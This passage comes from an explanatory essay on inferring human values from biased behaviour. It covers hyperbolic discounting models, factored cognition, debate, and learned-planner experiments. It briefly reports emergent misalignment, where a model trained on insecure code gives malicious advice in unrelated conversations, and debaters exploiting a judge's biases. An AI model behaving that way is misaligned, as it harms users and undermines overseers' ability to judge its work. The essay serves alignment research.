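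To get data, they and colleagues at Oxford asked volunteers how likely it was that statements about politics and numerical estimates were true. The volunteers judged each statement several times, with more time to think each time. Ought (2018) reported that the dataset was poorly suited to the question. Two team members tried to predict the slow judgements by hand, found it very hard, and did about as well as a simple statistical model. Stuhlmüller alone had spent about 400 hours on the project, for what Ought called relatively little scientific gain. Ought still considered the problem important, but decided to return to it only with data from its other project.

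That project was *factored cognition*, which means answering a hard question by breaking it into small pieces and giving each piece to someone who doesn't know the whole question. It tested Paul Christiano's idea of *amplification*. A person answers a question with the help of several copies of an AI system, which makes the person slower but more capable. A new system then learns to give the same answers quickly, and the process repeats with the new system as the helper. If every piece is small enough for a person to check, people can in principle oversee a system that reasons better than they do. It is uncertain whether most thinking can be broken down this way. Evans told Davey that people often rely on intuition, which is much harder to break down.

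A second grant from the Future of Life Institute, for $225,000, supported this work from 2018. The proposal, *Factored Cognition*, gives a reason for moving on from IRL: an agent trained that way might stop being aligned once its cognitive resources exceed its overseer's. This objection would apply even to an IRL system with a good list of human biases.

Ought used people because AI systems could not yet do the job. In some experiments in 2018 and 2019, one person read a long text and did a task, and another, who had seen much less of the text, had to judge the work. The first person stood in for a far more capable machine, and the second for a human overseer.

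Ought's support came from a small circle. Christiano sat on its board, donated to it, and advised Open Philanthropy on technical questions. Open Philanthropy's *Ought — General Support (2018)* lists Christiano's enthusiasm and the funder's trust in his judgement among the reasons for a first grant of $525,000. Ought (2020) announced new donations of $3.8 million, over nine-tenths of it from Open Philanthropy and Christiano. The funding shows that some well-informed people preferred amplification to preference inference, but it reflects few independent judgements.

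Evans and Stuhlmüller abandoned explicit models of bias because they had come to think the problem was harder than it looked and were worried about systems more capable than their overseers. Stuhlmüller had also wanted to build reasoning tools all along. They never tested the models in a large trial. Others kept working on the original question. Shah and colleagues published their study in 2019, and in 2020 Tan Zhi-Xuan, then a doctoral student at MIT, worked with Tenenbaum and Mansinghka on inferring the goals of people whose plans can fail.

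In 2021 Ought began building Elicit, a product that started as a forecasting assistant, but users mostly wanted help reviewing scientific literature. Literature reviews already divide into steps that people can check, such as finding papers, discarding unsuitable ones and extracting the details of each experiment. In *AMA*, a question-and-answer session, Ought's staff described Elicit as an implementation of factored cognition, because they supervised the steps of its reasoning and not just its answers. Ought sold Elicit's intellectual property to a new company of the same name, and most of the staff moved there (Ought, 2023). Elicit's *Our team* lists Stuhlmüller as chief executive, and Foresight Institute's *Andreas Stuhlmüller* describes the company as now focused on the life sciences.

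### From people to language models

Evans's later work is mostly about language models. It includes *TruthfulQA* (2021), a set of questions that tests whether models repeat common human misconceptions. The larger models he and his co-authors tested did worse. The problem resembles the one in IRL because a system that learns from what people write can learn their errors along with their knowledge. The difference is that the researchers had a list of correct answers, which nobody has for values.

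He now directs Truthful AI, a non-profit research group in Berkeley, and is an affiliate of CHAI. In the 80,000 Hours interview *Owain Evans on emergent misalignment, evil AI personas, and subliminal learning*, he describes training a model to write insecure code for users who hadn't asked for it. The model then behaved badly in unrelated conversations, for example by giving malicious advice. Most of this effect disappeared when the users in the training data had asked for insecure code, say for a computer security class.

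Evans has no full explanation, but he suggests that the training may push the model towards a character who would write such code, and that a generally malicious assistant is more probable beforehand than one who is malicious only about code. This reasoning has the same form as inverse planning, with a prior over characters instead of goals. The security class, like the blanket in the infant experiment, gives an innocent reason for an odd action. But Evans is trying to explain how a model generalises, and none of these experiments uses behaviour to infer what a human values.

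Long Ouyang, whom Stanford CoCoLab lists as a former graduate student and postdoctoral researcher, took another path from Goodman's lab. His 2015 grant was for *program synthesis*, software that writes programs from a user's examples. Davey (2017), in *How to Design AIs That Understand What Humans Want*, describes one of his tests, in which people see A, AAA and AAAAA and guess the rule. Most readers will think of "an odd number of As", although "any number of As" fits too. Suppose a teacher picks three different strings at random from those of one to six As that fit the rule. If the rule is "odd", the teacher has to show these three. If it is "any number", the chance of picking these three is 1 in 20. A synthesiser that only checks whether a rule fits the examples can't tell the two rules apart, and Ouyang wanted to build one that would take into account why the user had chosen those examples.

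By 2022 Ouyang was at OpenAI. In *Training Language Models to Follow Instructions with Human Feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) used people's demonstrations and rankings to turn GPT-3 into InstructGPT, which was better at following instructions. People preferred the answers of a version with 1.3 billion parameters to those of the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion. Ouyang's aim was the same in both projects, a computer that does what its user means, but the methods differed. InstructGPT learned from rankings of answers, without an explicit model of how a user chooses examples. His career therefore shows a clearer link between the lab and InstructGPT than between the two methods.

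### Experiments on human judges

Irving and Askell (2019), in *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists*, proposed another use for psychology. They started from the plan of asking people many questions about what they want and training a system on the answers. The answers depend on people's biases and on the wording of the questions, and no advance in machine learning will reveal how much, so they wanted social scientists to find out by experiment. They named Ought's work and the research on hyperbolic discounting as predecessors.

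Their main example was *debate*, in which two AI systems argue for different answers and a person picks the winner. In a debate about where someone should go on holiday, one system proposes Alaska and the other Bali. The first objects that the person's passport won't arrive in time for Bali. The second replies that an express service takes only two weeks, and wins. The judge only has to recognise that this answers the objection, and doesn't need to have already known about the express service. Irving and Askell hoped that the most convincing arguments would be the true and useful ones.

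AI systems in 2019 could not argue well enough to test this, so people would play both the debaters and the judge. Researchers could then learn which questions people judge well, and how to improve their judgement, before AI systems were ready to debate.

Evans and colleagues need a model of people's mistakes to correct for them when inferring a reward function, whereas in a debate the opponent can point out a mistake, so nobody has to list people's biases in advance. Debate does require a judge who will change their mind. Irving and Askell expected that debate would correct a judge's biases above a certain level of ability, and that below it the debaters would learn to exploit them. They presented this as an intuition and did not say where the threshold lies.

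They also had to say what counts as a right answer when people are biased. They suggested the answer a person would give with full knowledge, unlimited time and their biases pointed out. Philosophers call this *reflective equilibrium*, but they doubted whether the idea is well defined for real people. They quote the economist Robert Sugden, who denies that a human being is a rational agent inside an error-prone psychological shell. If Sugden is right, IRL has the same difficulty, because modelling a person as a reward function inside a biased planner assumes just such an agent.

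## The case for writing known biases into the model

Psychologists and economists have spent decades documenting how people depart from rational choice. Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman argue that a machine inferring someone's values should use those findings. If people overweight immediate rewards, researchers can build a planner that does the same, then look for the rewards, beliefs and strength of bias that best explain what a person did. An unbiased planner can be one of the possibilities, so researchers don't have to assume that everyone is biased. In their slides, Evans and colleagues add that a system that inferred biases and preferences together could also help people overcome their biases.

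A rational planner with false beliefs can account for a good deal of odd behaviour, such as a trip to a closed café, but not all of it. The textbook *agentmodels.org*, which Evans and Stuhlmüller wrote with John Salvatier and Daniel Filan, makes the case for including biases as well, using the example of a smoker who wants to quit, here called Fred. Fred knows the health risks and knows from experience how cravings feel. A rational agent changes its beliefs only when it observes something. A craving changes what Fred wants but is not evidence about the world, so it wouldn't lead a rational agent to believe, for a few minutes each day, that smoking is worthwhile.

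Random error doesn't explain Fred's smoking any better. With two options, noise alone never makes someone pick the worse one more than half the time, but Fred smokes every day. A very low β would also make Fred's other decisions erratic, whereas people who go badly wrong in one part of life are often sensible in the rest.

### Discounting that reverses preferences

The bias that Evans and colleagues chose to model is *time inconsistency*, in which people make plans and later abandon them without having learned anything new. Someone decides in the evening to get up early, for example, and in the morning prefers to sleep in. The best-known formal account is *hyperbolic discounting*. A reward R that is d steps away counts at present as

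R / (1 + kd)

where k sets how strongly the person discounts, and k = 0 means not at all. If k = 1 and each step is a day, $100 now counts as 100 and $110 tomorrow as 55, so the person takes the $100. With both payments 30 days further off, the scores are 3.23 and 3.44, and the person would rather wait for the $110. When the thirtieth day comes, they change their mind. According to *agentmodels.org*, most people who face this choice a month ahead prefer the $110, and a significant proportion of them reverse when the $100 is available at once.

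The same thing can happen on a walk to dinner. Suppose the shortest route to a café takes five steps and passes a donut shop after three. The donut is worth 10, the café meal is worth 18, k = 1, and walking carries no penalty. At the start, the donut scores 10/4 = 2.5 and the café 18/6 = 3, so the walker prefers the café. At the shop's door, the donut scores 10 and the café, now two steps away, scores 18/3 = 6. The preference switches when the donut is one and a half steps away.

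Ordinary exponential discounting, which multiplies a reward by γ for each step of delay, never produces a switch like this. The walker prefers the café at the start if 18γ⁵ is greater than 10γ³, and at the door if 18γ² is greater than 10. Dividing the first condition by γ³ gives the second, so a walker with γ above about 0.75 prefers the café all the way, and one with a lower γ never does.

Economists also use other curves. A lecture from MIT OpenCourseWare presents *quasi-hyperbolic* discounting, which adds a single extra factor to the exponential model for everything that isn't happening now. The lecturer mentions a good deal of research on whether a period should be a day, a month or a year. The choice of curve can affect what an observer should expect. One step before the donut shop, the hyperbolic walker already prefers the donut, by 5 to 4.5. Both meals are still in the future at that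 point, so a quasi-hyperbolic walker applies the extra factor to both and, if γ is near 1, prefers the café until reaching the shop's door. If a friend offered at that point to make a binding reservation at the café, only the quasi-hyperbolic walker would accept.

### Naive and sophisticated planners

A discount curve doesn't settle what the walker will do, because planning also requires a forecast of one's own later choices. Evans and colleagues write the model as two equations:

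P(a | s,d) ∝ exp(β EU(s,a,d))

EU(s,a,d) = R(s,a)/(1 + kd) + E[EU(s′,a′,d+1)]

EU is the expected value of an action that lies d steps in the future, and E averages over the next state s′ and the next action a′. When the person actually acts, d = 0. The delay grows by one with each step they imagine, so they discount everything from today's standpoint. What remains is how they predict a′, and Evans and colleagues take two possibilities from the economics literature:

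- A *naive* agent predicts a′ from P(a′ | s′, d+1). It assumes that its future self will weigh the meals just as it weighs them now.
- A *sophisticated* agent predicts a′ from P(a′ | s′, 0). It knows that its future self will feel the pull of whatever is then close.

Two walkers who make no random errors face the choice above. The naive walker expects that, at the donut shop's door, the donut will be worth 2.5 to them and the café 3, so they plan to walk past and take the shortest route to the café. But at the door, the donut is worth 10 to them and the café 6, so they go in for a donut.

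The sophisticated walker correctly predicts that comparison, so they know the shortest route leads to the donut, which is worth 2.5 today. If a longer route avoids the donut shop and reaches the café in six steps, the meal there is worth 18/7 = 2.57 today, so they take the longer route. The naive walker would see no reason to. But if the longer route took seven steps, the meal would be worth only 2.25, and the sophisticated walker would take the shortest route even though they know they will give in to the donut.

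### What an observer can infer from each path

The map in the paper has two branches of the same donut chain, and anyone who wanted a donut should have gone to the one closer to the start. A person who heads for the café and then eats at the farther branch has therefore made a poor choice whichever food they prefer, and the observer needs some explanation for it. With only one donut shop, an observer would learn very little from the naive walker's path, because someone who had wanted a donut all along would walk the same three steps.

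Each restaurant in the model gives one reward on arrival and another a step later, so the model can represent food that is tempting at the door and disappointing afterwards. Suppose the donut in the example is worth 10 on arrival and −4 a step later, for a total of 6. Suppose also that the nearer branch is two steps from the start in the opposite direction. With k = 1, the nearer branch scores 10/3 − 4/4 = 2.33 at the start. The café still scores 3, so the naive walker sets off for it. At the farther branch's door, the donut scores 10 − 4/2 = 8 and the café scores 6, so the walker gives in to the donut.

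The observer works backwards from the path. If V is the value of the café meal, V has to be high enough for the walker to set out:

V/(1 + 5k) > 10/(1 + 2k) − 4/(1 + 3k)

It also has to be low enough for the walker to give in at the farther branch:

V/(1 + 2k) < 10 − 4/(1 + k)

The table gives the range of V that satisfies both conditions for several values of k.

| k | Café worth more than | Café worth less than |
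|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6 | 6 (no value fits) |
| 0.5 | 11.9 | 14.7 |
| 1 | 14 | 24 |
| 2 | 15.7 | 43.3 |

Without discounting, no value of the café explains the path, so an observer who rules discounting out has to attribute the path to random error. An observer who allows for discounting can't tell how strong it is, or exactly how much the café is worth, but for every k that permits this path, the café is worth more than the donut's total of 6. The path is therefore evidence of a preference for the café, even though it ends in a donut. Evans and colleagues found the same pattern. Their model infers that the walker is either very erratic or naive, and that a naive walker must value the café more than the donut, though not by too much.

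The sophisticated walker's detour similarly narrows the range of values the café could have. If k = 1 and the detour takes six steps, the café must be worth more than 16.3, or the walker would have gone to the nearer donut shop. It must also be worth less than 24, or the walker could have trusted themselves to walk past the farther one.

A false belief could also explain the detour. The map includes a noodle shop, which is closed in one version of the problem. Someone who wanted noodles and thought the shop was open might take the longer route, find it shut, and settle for the café. To allow for this, the model gives the walker initial beliefs p(s) about the state of the world, which change with observation as in a POMDP.

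The detour suggests that the walker likes noodles a lot if they were confident the noodle shop was open, but it is no evidence of their taste for noodles if they knew the shop was closed. As with the student and the food trucks, the observer has to infer the belief and the preference together.

The full model therefore describes a person by five quantities: their initial beliefs p(s), their reward function R, their type (no discounting, naive or sophisticated), their discount constant k, and their rationality parameter β. With θ standing for all five, the observer's conclusion is

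P(θ | actions) ∝ P(actions | θ) P(θ)

Evans and colleagues gave each quantity a uniform prior over a limited range, divided the ranges into a grid, and calculated the probability of every combination. This is feasible only for very small problems. To find the probability that the person prefers the café to the donut, the observer adds up the probabilities of all the combinations in which the café is worth more, whatever the bias.

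The next test used three dinners by the same person, two at the donut chain and one at the café by way of the detour. A version of the model without time inconsistency inferred a preference for donuts. It could only account for the detour as noise, so its predictions about the person's later choices were vague. The full model gave a probability of 0.59 to a preference for the café, and that figure rises if large random errors are assumed to be less likely. Odds of 1.4 to 1 are modest, but three dinners are very little data. A large part of the appeal of building in known biases is that a bias with one adjustable number leaves little to learn, so a single detour can outweigh two visits to the donut chain.

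### The comparison with human judges

To check whether these inferences are sensible, Evans and colleagues asked people to make them too. In their first experiment, 120 participants saw either the naive walker's path or the detour. Participants knew that the walker was well informed, and they had already seen two earlier dinners that suggested a preference for the café. They then rated, from 1 to 3, the four explanations that people in a pilot study had written most often. They rated temptation highest for the naive walker's path and avoiding temptation highest for the detour, above alternatives such as a wish for variety or a liking for long walks. The earlier dinners made this easier by showing participants what the walker normally preferred.

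In the second experiment, 31 people explained the naive path in their own words and 40 explained the detour, without the help of seeing earlier dinners or being told that the walker was well informed. They mentioned false beliefs and simple preferences more often than temptation. One wrote that the walker did not know about the closer donut store, and another that the walker had wanted noodles and found the shop closed.

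The model also rated temptation lower. As the table above shows, temptation accounts for the naive path only if the café's value falls within a certain range, whereas someone who had never heard of the nearer branch would take the same path for many different values. Bayes' rule favours the second explanation because it depends less on coincidence. Evans and colleagues report that the people and the model agreed on the three highest-scoring kinds of explanation, but this was a weak test because the only other category was "other".

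In the third experiment, 50 people saw the two donut dinners and the café dinner, and judged which food the person preferred. Of these, 27 (54%) chose the café. This share can't be compared directly with the model's 0.59, which is a degree of confidence. If all 50 people had been 59% confident that the person preferred the café, all 50 should have answered "café". The paper gives a 95% interval of 7 percentage points either way, but that is only about one standard error for a sample of this size. A correct 95% interval would run from roughly 40% to 68%, so the majority could easily be due to chance. The result is more convincing as evidence that people don't simply count choices, because if they did, nearly everyone would have answered "donuts", and only about half did.

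All three experiments use human judgement as the standard of correctness. Evans and colleagues recognise this as a weakness and list finding an alternative as a priority for further work. If people share a mistaken theory of temptation, the inferences of a model built on that theory will match their judgements perfectly. The standard also doesn't work when a decision is too complicated for an onlooker to judge, and these are the cases the research is meant to reach.

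Behaviour itself offers some independent evidence. People who foresee a temptation often restrict their own later choices, and *agentmodels.org* gives the example of someone who arranges for another person to drag them out of bed in the morning. Neither a rational agent nor a naive one would have a reason to do this, so it is good evidence that the person expects to change their mind and doesn't want to.

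It does not show, however, whether a machine should serve the person's evening preference for getting up or their morning preference for staying in bed. The model favours the evening preference because it treats the person's rewards before any discounting as their preferences, and k as part of the planner. Evans and colleagues made that choice when they wrote the equations, and observing more mornings could not have settled it.

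### Biases as lines in a program

Researchers usually have to work out an inference method for each new model of the person. Evans and colleagues avoided this by writing their agents in WebPPL, a *probabilistic programming language* that Goodman and Stuhlmüller designed. A program in such a language can make random draws, and the language calculates how likely each result is under the conditions the programmer sets.

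The textbook introduces the idea with the example of Tom, who wants pizza and can go to an Italian restaurant that serves it or a French one that doesn't. The program draws restaurants at random and discards every case in which Tom doesn't get pizza. Only the Italian restaurant is left, so the program has planned by inference. If the programmer weights each case by exp(β × value) instead of discarding any, the result is the softmax rule.

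For a longer plan, the program needs two functions that call each other. One chooses an action based on its expected value. The other calculates that expected value, calling the first function to predict what the agent will do next. Most biases are small changes to one of these functions. To add hyperbolic discounting, the programmer divides each reward by 1 + k × delay. To turn a naive agent into a sophisticated one, the programmer changes only the delay passed in the call that predicts the next action, from the current delay plus one to 0.

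To infer someone's preferences, an outer layer of the program draws a reward function, k, β and the other unknowns from the prior, runs the agent with them, and weights each draw by the probability that this agent would take the observed actions. The programmer can change the bias without changing the outer layer, which only requires an agent that it can run.

The textbook teaches readers to build such agents, starting with Tom's single choice. Readers can edit the code and run it in their browsers.

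### Limits on thinking

People also make mistakes because they have limited time and memory, which the textbook calls *cognitive bounds*. Any agent with finite resources will fail on a large enough problem. The textbook classes time inconsistency as a bias instead, because a simple computer program can easily avoid it. It doesn't claim firm scientific support for this distinction, since a bias may itself be a way to save effort.

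A companion paper, *Learning the Preferences of Bounded Agents*, extended the method to such limits in the autumn of 2015. In one example, a hiker named John can climb either a tall, spectacular peak with a small risk of disaster or a shorter one. Suppose the probability of disaster is 1% and a disaster would lower his utility by 1,000. If John is rational and climbs the tall peak, he must value it at least 10 more than the shorter one.

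But John may plan by imagining a few climbs and averaging how they turn out. If he imagines ten, there is a 90% chance (0.99¹⁰) that none ends in disaster, and he will then choose the tall peak even if he only slightly prefers it. If the risk is 5%, a rational John would choose the tall peak only if he valued it at least 50 more, but a John who imagines ten climbs still overlooks the danger 60% of the time. An observer who assumes he is rational therefore infers a stronger preference for tall peaks as the danger grows. According to Kumar's account of the paper, assuming an optimal agent can lead to arbitrarily bad mistakes.

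The paper also considers *myopic* agents, which plan only a few steps ahead. In the textbook's version, a person repeatedly chooses between two options. One always gives chocolate. The other gives either champagne every time or nothing every time, and the person thinks there is a 30% chance it is champagne. Champagne is worth 20 to them, and the observer wants to know the value of chocolate, c. The person never tries the second option.

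With T choices left, a rational person who prefers champagne compares the certain cT with the expected result of trying the second option once and then sticking with whatever is better:

0.3 × 20T + 0.7 × c(T − 1)

They refuse to experiment only if c is greater than 6T/(0.3T + 0.7). This threshold is 9.2 when two choices remain and 16.2 when ten remain, because a discovery is worth more when there is longer to enjoy it. A person who looks only at the next choice compares c with 0.3 × 20 = 6, however many choices remain. So if someone passes up ten chances to try the second option, an observer who assumes rationality concludes that they like chocolate nearly as much as champagne, while one who allows for myopia can't rule out that they like chocolate less than a third as much as champagne.

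The textbook combines these additions in a single description of a person, which has the quantities from the restaurant model plus a limit on how far ahead the person plans.

### Modelling one error at a time

A model of this kind can only account for mistakes that a researcher has thought to include. Suppose the walker who passed up the nearer donut shop had forgotten about it. A model that includes discounting but not forgetting would explain the path by temptation and infer a preference for the café, although the walker wanted a donut from the start. Later researchers have modelled more kinds of error, mostly one at a time. Some also avoided relying on human judges by using tasks in which they already knew the person's goal.

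*Exploring Hierarchy-Aware Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Chris Cundy and Daniel Filan, 2018) models people who plan in large chunks. For example, a traveller might decide to go to the main station and work out the rest from there, even if this means missing a shorter route. Cundy and Filan tested the model on players of Wikispeedia, a game in which people try to get from one Wikipedia article to another by clicking links. The game records each player's target, so the model's predictions could be checked. It predicted the targets much more accurately than a standard Bayesian method that ignores chunks.

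*Where Do You Think You're Going?*, a 2018 paper by Siddharth Reddy, Anca Dragan and Sergey Levine, models people who are wrong about the world's dynamics, meaning what their own actions will do. The walker who thinks the noodle shop is open is instead wrong about the world's state. Someone new to a video game may press the right button for the physics they imagine and still crash. An observer who sees only the crash can't tell a false belief from a strange goal, so Reddy and colleagues first used tasks with known goals to estimate what the person believes, then applied that estimate to other tasks. In a study with 12 people playing a lunar landing game, they used the estimate to translate each player's commands into ones that would have the effect the player expected, which improved their landings.

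These tests are stronger than a comparison with onlookers because the goals were known, but a game had assigned those goals. A Wikispeedia player who takes an inefficient route is clearly making a mistake, because the target is fixed and everyone agrees on it. There is no assigned target for a person who eats donuts, so it is harder to tell whether eating them is a mistake.

Some of the traits that researchers write into the planner may not be errors. *Risk-sensitive Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Coherent Risk Models* (Anirudha Majumdar and colleagues, 2017) describes people who give extra weight to bad outcomes. Its model scores an action by its expected cost under the most pessimistic of a set of probability distributions, whereas a standard model uses one distribution. In a test with ten people playing a driving game, it matched their driving more closely than a risk-neutral model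 did, especially when a collision was possible. A machine that treated this caution as a bias would correct for it and drive closer to the car in front, but most passengers would probably want the machine to treat it as one of their preferences.

In 2025, Banerjee and colleagues, whose simulated driver overlooked ice on the road, reversed the usual problem by taking the driver's goals as given and inferring what the driver tends to notice. Estimates like these could help an automated car account for the chance that the person in the next lane may not have seen a cyclist. They also applied the method to scenarios from recorded traffic, but the drivers whose attention they estimated were still simulated.

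All of these models assume that a person's error stays fixed while the observer watches, but people learn. In *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent*, Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026) consider someone who starts out acting badly and improves with practice. They assume either that the person's average loss, compared with the best fixed way of acting, shrinks towards zero, or that the person's behaviour approaches that of an optimal agent with softmax noise. For each assumption, they prove either that particular algorithms are guaranteed to learn the person's preferences to some degree, or that no such guarantee is possible. Neither assumption fits Fred, who has smoked for years while wanting to stop.

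## The case for learning biases from data

No list of human errors is complete, so Shah and colleagues propose learning the planner itself from data, including its biases. They agree that a researcher who knew all the biases in advance should use that knowledge, but they worry about one who assumes the wrong bias. Suppose an assistant program attributes the graduate student's missed deadline to hyperbolic discounting, when the student had underestimated the work. The program might infer that the student enjoys long nights of writing for their own sake, and give the student more work to do.

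### A planner built from a neural network

Shah and colleagues treat the planner as a function that takes a map and a set of rewards and returns a policy. The standard way to compute an optimal policy on a small map is *value iteration*. In each round, the computer applies the formula for Q(s,a) to every possible step from every square, using the current values of the neighbouring squares. It then sets each square's value to the value of its best step. Each round spreads the effect of a reward about one square further, so after enough rounds the values reflect rewards anywhere on the map.

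A *value iteration network* is a neural network whose layers copy the steps of value iteration. Some layers take weighted sums over neighbouring squares, and others pick the largest result. In ordinary value iteration the weights are the true transition probabilities, but the network learns its weights from examples, so it can also learn distorted ones. To imitate an overconfident walker, who thinks that steps hardly ever slip sideways, the network needs weights that put too much probability on the intended square.

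Researchers who know the rewards can adjust such a network's weights until its policies match those of the demonstrator, the person they are observing. If they already trust the weights, they can hold the weights fixed and adjust the rewards instead. Both methods use gradient descent, which changes the weights or rewards in many small steps, each of which reduces the mismatch.

### What the observer has to assume

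Armstrong and Mindermann proved that if the planner can be anything, every reward function is compatible with every record of behaviour. Shah and colleagues accept this and look for modest assumptions under which learning biases from data might still work.

Shah and colleagues first assume that a person plans in the same way in similar situations. In the code, a single network therefore has to account for the person's behaviour on all the maps. Neural networks tend to find simple patterns, so the network is unlikely to learn a separate rule for each map. Shah and colleagues call this assumption strong, because people may use different rules of thumb for different kinds of task.

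Consistent behaviour across maps is not enough to identify a person's rewards. A walker might plan well and prefer the café to the donut store. A second planner, with the sign of every reward reversed, including the penalty for walking, would take exactly the same routes on every map if it always sought the worst result by its own rewards. A machine that inferred the reversed rewards and pursued them competently would do the person as much harm as it could.

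Shah and colleagues try two ways of excluding this. One is to suppose that the observer knows what the person wanted in some of the tasks. The algorithm then has two steps:

1. Train the network on the tasks with known rewards, adjusting its weights until it reproduces the person's policies.
2. Freeze the weights, and adjust the rewards in the remaining tasks until the network reproduces the person's policies there too.

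For example, the observer may know that on certain evenings the walker wanted the café but still went into every donut store on the way. The network can learn this habit, and a visit to a donut store on a later map is then much weaker evidence that the walker prefers donuts.

It is hard to know exactly what someone wants, even in a few tasks. In an interview with Shah, Filan (2020) suggests paying people in lottery tickets. A person may not value $200 exactly twice as much as $100, but two tickets give twice the chance of winning, so under expected utility theory they are worth exactly twice as much as one. This works only if people weigh probabilities correctly, but overconfidence and underconfidence are among the biases the method is supposed to discover.

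The other way is to suppose that the person is close to optimal. The observer then needs no known rewards, and the algorithm has four steps:

1. Generate random maps and rewards, and compute the optimal policy for each.
2. Train the network on these policies, so that it starts out as a nearly perfect planner.
3. Hold the weights fixed, and make a first estimate of the person's rewards from their behaviour.
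4. Adjust the weights and the rewards together until they fit the behaviour as closely as possible.

The last step does not constrain the network to stay near its starting point. The method relies on gradient descent finding a good fit near the optimal planner before it gets close to a planner that seeks the worst result. Filan objected that the strength of this assumption then depends on incidental settings, such as the length of training, and proposed an explicit penalty for moving away from the optimal weights. Shah thought this was probably better, and explained that starting from the optimal planner was the first approach that came to mind and had seemed to work.

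### Twelve simulated demonstrators

The demonstrators in the experiment were programs, so Shah and colleagues knew their true rewards. The programs moved around random 14-by-14 grids in which seven squares carried a positive or negative reward. One program planned optimally. The others were a naive and a sophisticated hyperbolic discounter, a myopic planner that took only nearby rewards into account, and an overconfident and an underconfident planner, which misjudged how reliably their steps would succeed. Each of the six came in two versions, one that always chose the action it rated best and one that made random errors according to the softmax rule.

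For each demonstrator, the observer received 8,000 policies. The algorithm with known rewards trained the network on 7,000 of them, with their rewards, and inferred the rewards behind the other 1,000. The algorithm with the near-optimal start received no rewards, but had a further 7,000 policies from a simulated optimal agent. A policy shows what the demonstrator would do from every square of the grid, so the observer had far more information than a few walks would provide. Shah and colleagues ran everything ten times with different random seeds.

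They scored each inferred reward function by giving it to a perfect planner and measuring what percentage of the maximum true reward the planner collected. Positive and negative rewards were about equally common, so an arbitrary reward function should score around zero.

They compared the two learning algorithms with networks trained to imitate either an optimal agent or a softmax agent and then left unchanged. They also tested an exact planner as a model of an optimal demonstrator. It ran value iteration with a smooth substitute for the maximum so that gradient descent would work.

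### What learning the planner gained and lost

When the demonstrator was optimal, the exact planner recovered 98.1% of the possible reward, and the two learning algorithms recovered about 87%. From this comparison, Shah and colleagues conclude that the gain from learning biases is "dwarfed" by the loss from replacing an exact planner with a neural network.

The loss comes from the network. A network trained only to imitate optimal agents, and so with the right assumption built in, also scored 87.3%. Its ten rounds of value iteration were too few to carry information across the grid, and Shah told Filan that the horizon was probably too short for it to represent perfect planning. But an optimal demonstrator has no biases to learn, so this comparison can show only the loss from learning, not any benefit.

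The paper's appendix gives the scores for all twelve demonstrators. The table averages them.

| Observer's model of the demonstrator | Six without random errors | Six with random errors | All twelve |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact planner, assumed optimal | 95.8% | 48.1% | 71.9% |
| Network, assumed optimal | 86.6% | 47.4% | 67.0% |
| Network, assumed softmax | 74.6% | 84.8% | 79.7% |
| Network, learned with known rewards | 86.6% | 92.5% | 89.5% |
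| Network, learned from a near-optimal start | 87.0% | 85.8% | 86.4% |
| Network, learned with neither | 2.6% | 2.6% | 2.6% |

Over all twelve demonstrators, the exact planner did much worse than either learning algorithm. It scored only 8.7% on both the demonstrator whose sole fault was random error and the noisy overconfident one. The network that assumed an optimal demonstrator also failed on these two, scoring 8.5% and 7.0%, so exact planning was not the cause. Both methods treated every step as deliberate. The network that assumed a softmax agent scored 90.7% and 84.1% on the same two demonstrators.

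An observer whose assumptions are right loses about 11 percentage points by using a neural network, while one whose assumptions about noise are wrong can lose 80 or more. Neither figure shows whether a learned planner beats the most obvious alternative, an exact planner that allows for random errors, because Shah and colleagues did not include one. Shah told Filan that such a planner would do better than the softmax network in the table, which had to approximate.

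The results are also weaker evidence about bias than the averages suggest. The exact planner scored above 96% on four of the five biased demonstrators that made no random errors, even though it assumed they had no biases. It scored 87.5% on the fifth, the myopic planner, which may never notice the best square on the map. Shah explained to Filan that the score depended mostly on identifying that square. An observer who assumes optimality can usually do this if the demonstrator ends up there, however odd the route. The naive discounter, like the donut eater, can instead give in to a smaller reward on the way and stay there, yet the exact planner still scored 96.1% on it.

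The known-rewards algorithm could gain both by learning a bias and by learning that some demonstrators are noisy. Comparing it with whichever fixed network had the right assumption about noise separates the two gains. For the hyperbolic discounters, learning the planner added 4 to 5 points when they made no random errors and 21 to 24 points when they did. For the other eight demonstrators, it lowered the score by about a point on average. The gain for discounters is good evidence that a network can learn a bias that nobody has described to it. Much of the rest of the algorithm's lead came from handling noise, which an ordinary Bayesian model can do by estimating β.

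Known rewards helped less than Shah had expected. They raised the average only from 86.4% to 89.5%, and the whole difference came from the two noisy discounters. On the other ten demonstrators, the algorithm that starts by assuming near-optimal planning did slightly better. Nearly all of these demonstrators planned fairly well, so that assumption was close to true. It would be less safe for someone like Fred, the smoker, who makes the same mistake every day.

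### Good predictions from meaningless rewards

The last row of the table comes from a version that adjusted the weights and rewards together from a random start, with no known rewards and no initial training on optimal agents. It recovered almost none of the possible reward, even though it predicted the demonstrators' actions better than any other method.

Shah and colleagues measured this on new maps, with the rewards in the same places but the walls moved. The version with the random start predicted the most actions correctly for all twelve demonstrators. It scored between 62% and 73%, which was 5 to 9 percentage points more than the next best method. No method could get close to 100%, because a square often has several equally good actions. The exact planner predicted only 20% to 26%, little better than guessing among the five possible actions. Yet its inferred rewards were nearly perfect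 when the demonstrator was optimal.

The two results are compatible because the weights and the rewards only have to fit each other. If the network plans towards low rewards, a reversed set of rewards will produce the right predictions. Countless less tidy arrangements also work, with rewards that produce the right predictions only when used with this network. A perfect planner maximises these rewards, so it goes to the wrong squares.

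Machine learning researchers usually choose between models by testing them on held-out data. Here that test would have selected the model with the worthless rewards. Shah and colleagues could see the problem because they had written the true rewards themselves, but nobody has them for a real person. Any later method that learns about people from their behaviour therefore has to be judged on whether it recovers what they want, as well as on how well it predicts what they do.

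### Foresight that changes with the situation

Shah and colleagues recommend a middle course between learning everything and assuming particular biases. Kim, Jeong and colleagues (2026) take such a course in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with State-Dependent Foresight for Human Decision-Making*. They assume that people plan only a limited number of steps ahead, and infer from the data how that number varies from moment to moment. A pedestrian might plan only a step or two ahead while dodging a car, and further ahead on a quiet stretch of road.

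Kim and colleagues use a form of *adversarial* IRL. One network learns to distinguish real people's recorded actions from simulated people's actions, while the simulated people's policies change to make this harder. The reward function comes from this network, which in effect scores how typical an action is of the real people. Kim and colleagues train several policies on the same reward function, each with a different depth of planning, and then fit a *router*, another network that sets how much weight each policy gets in a given situation.

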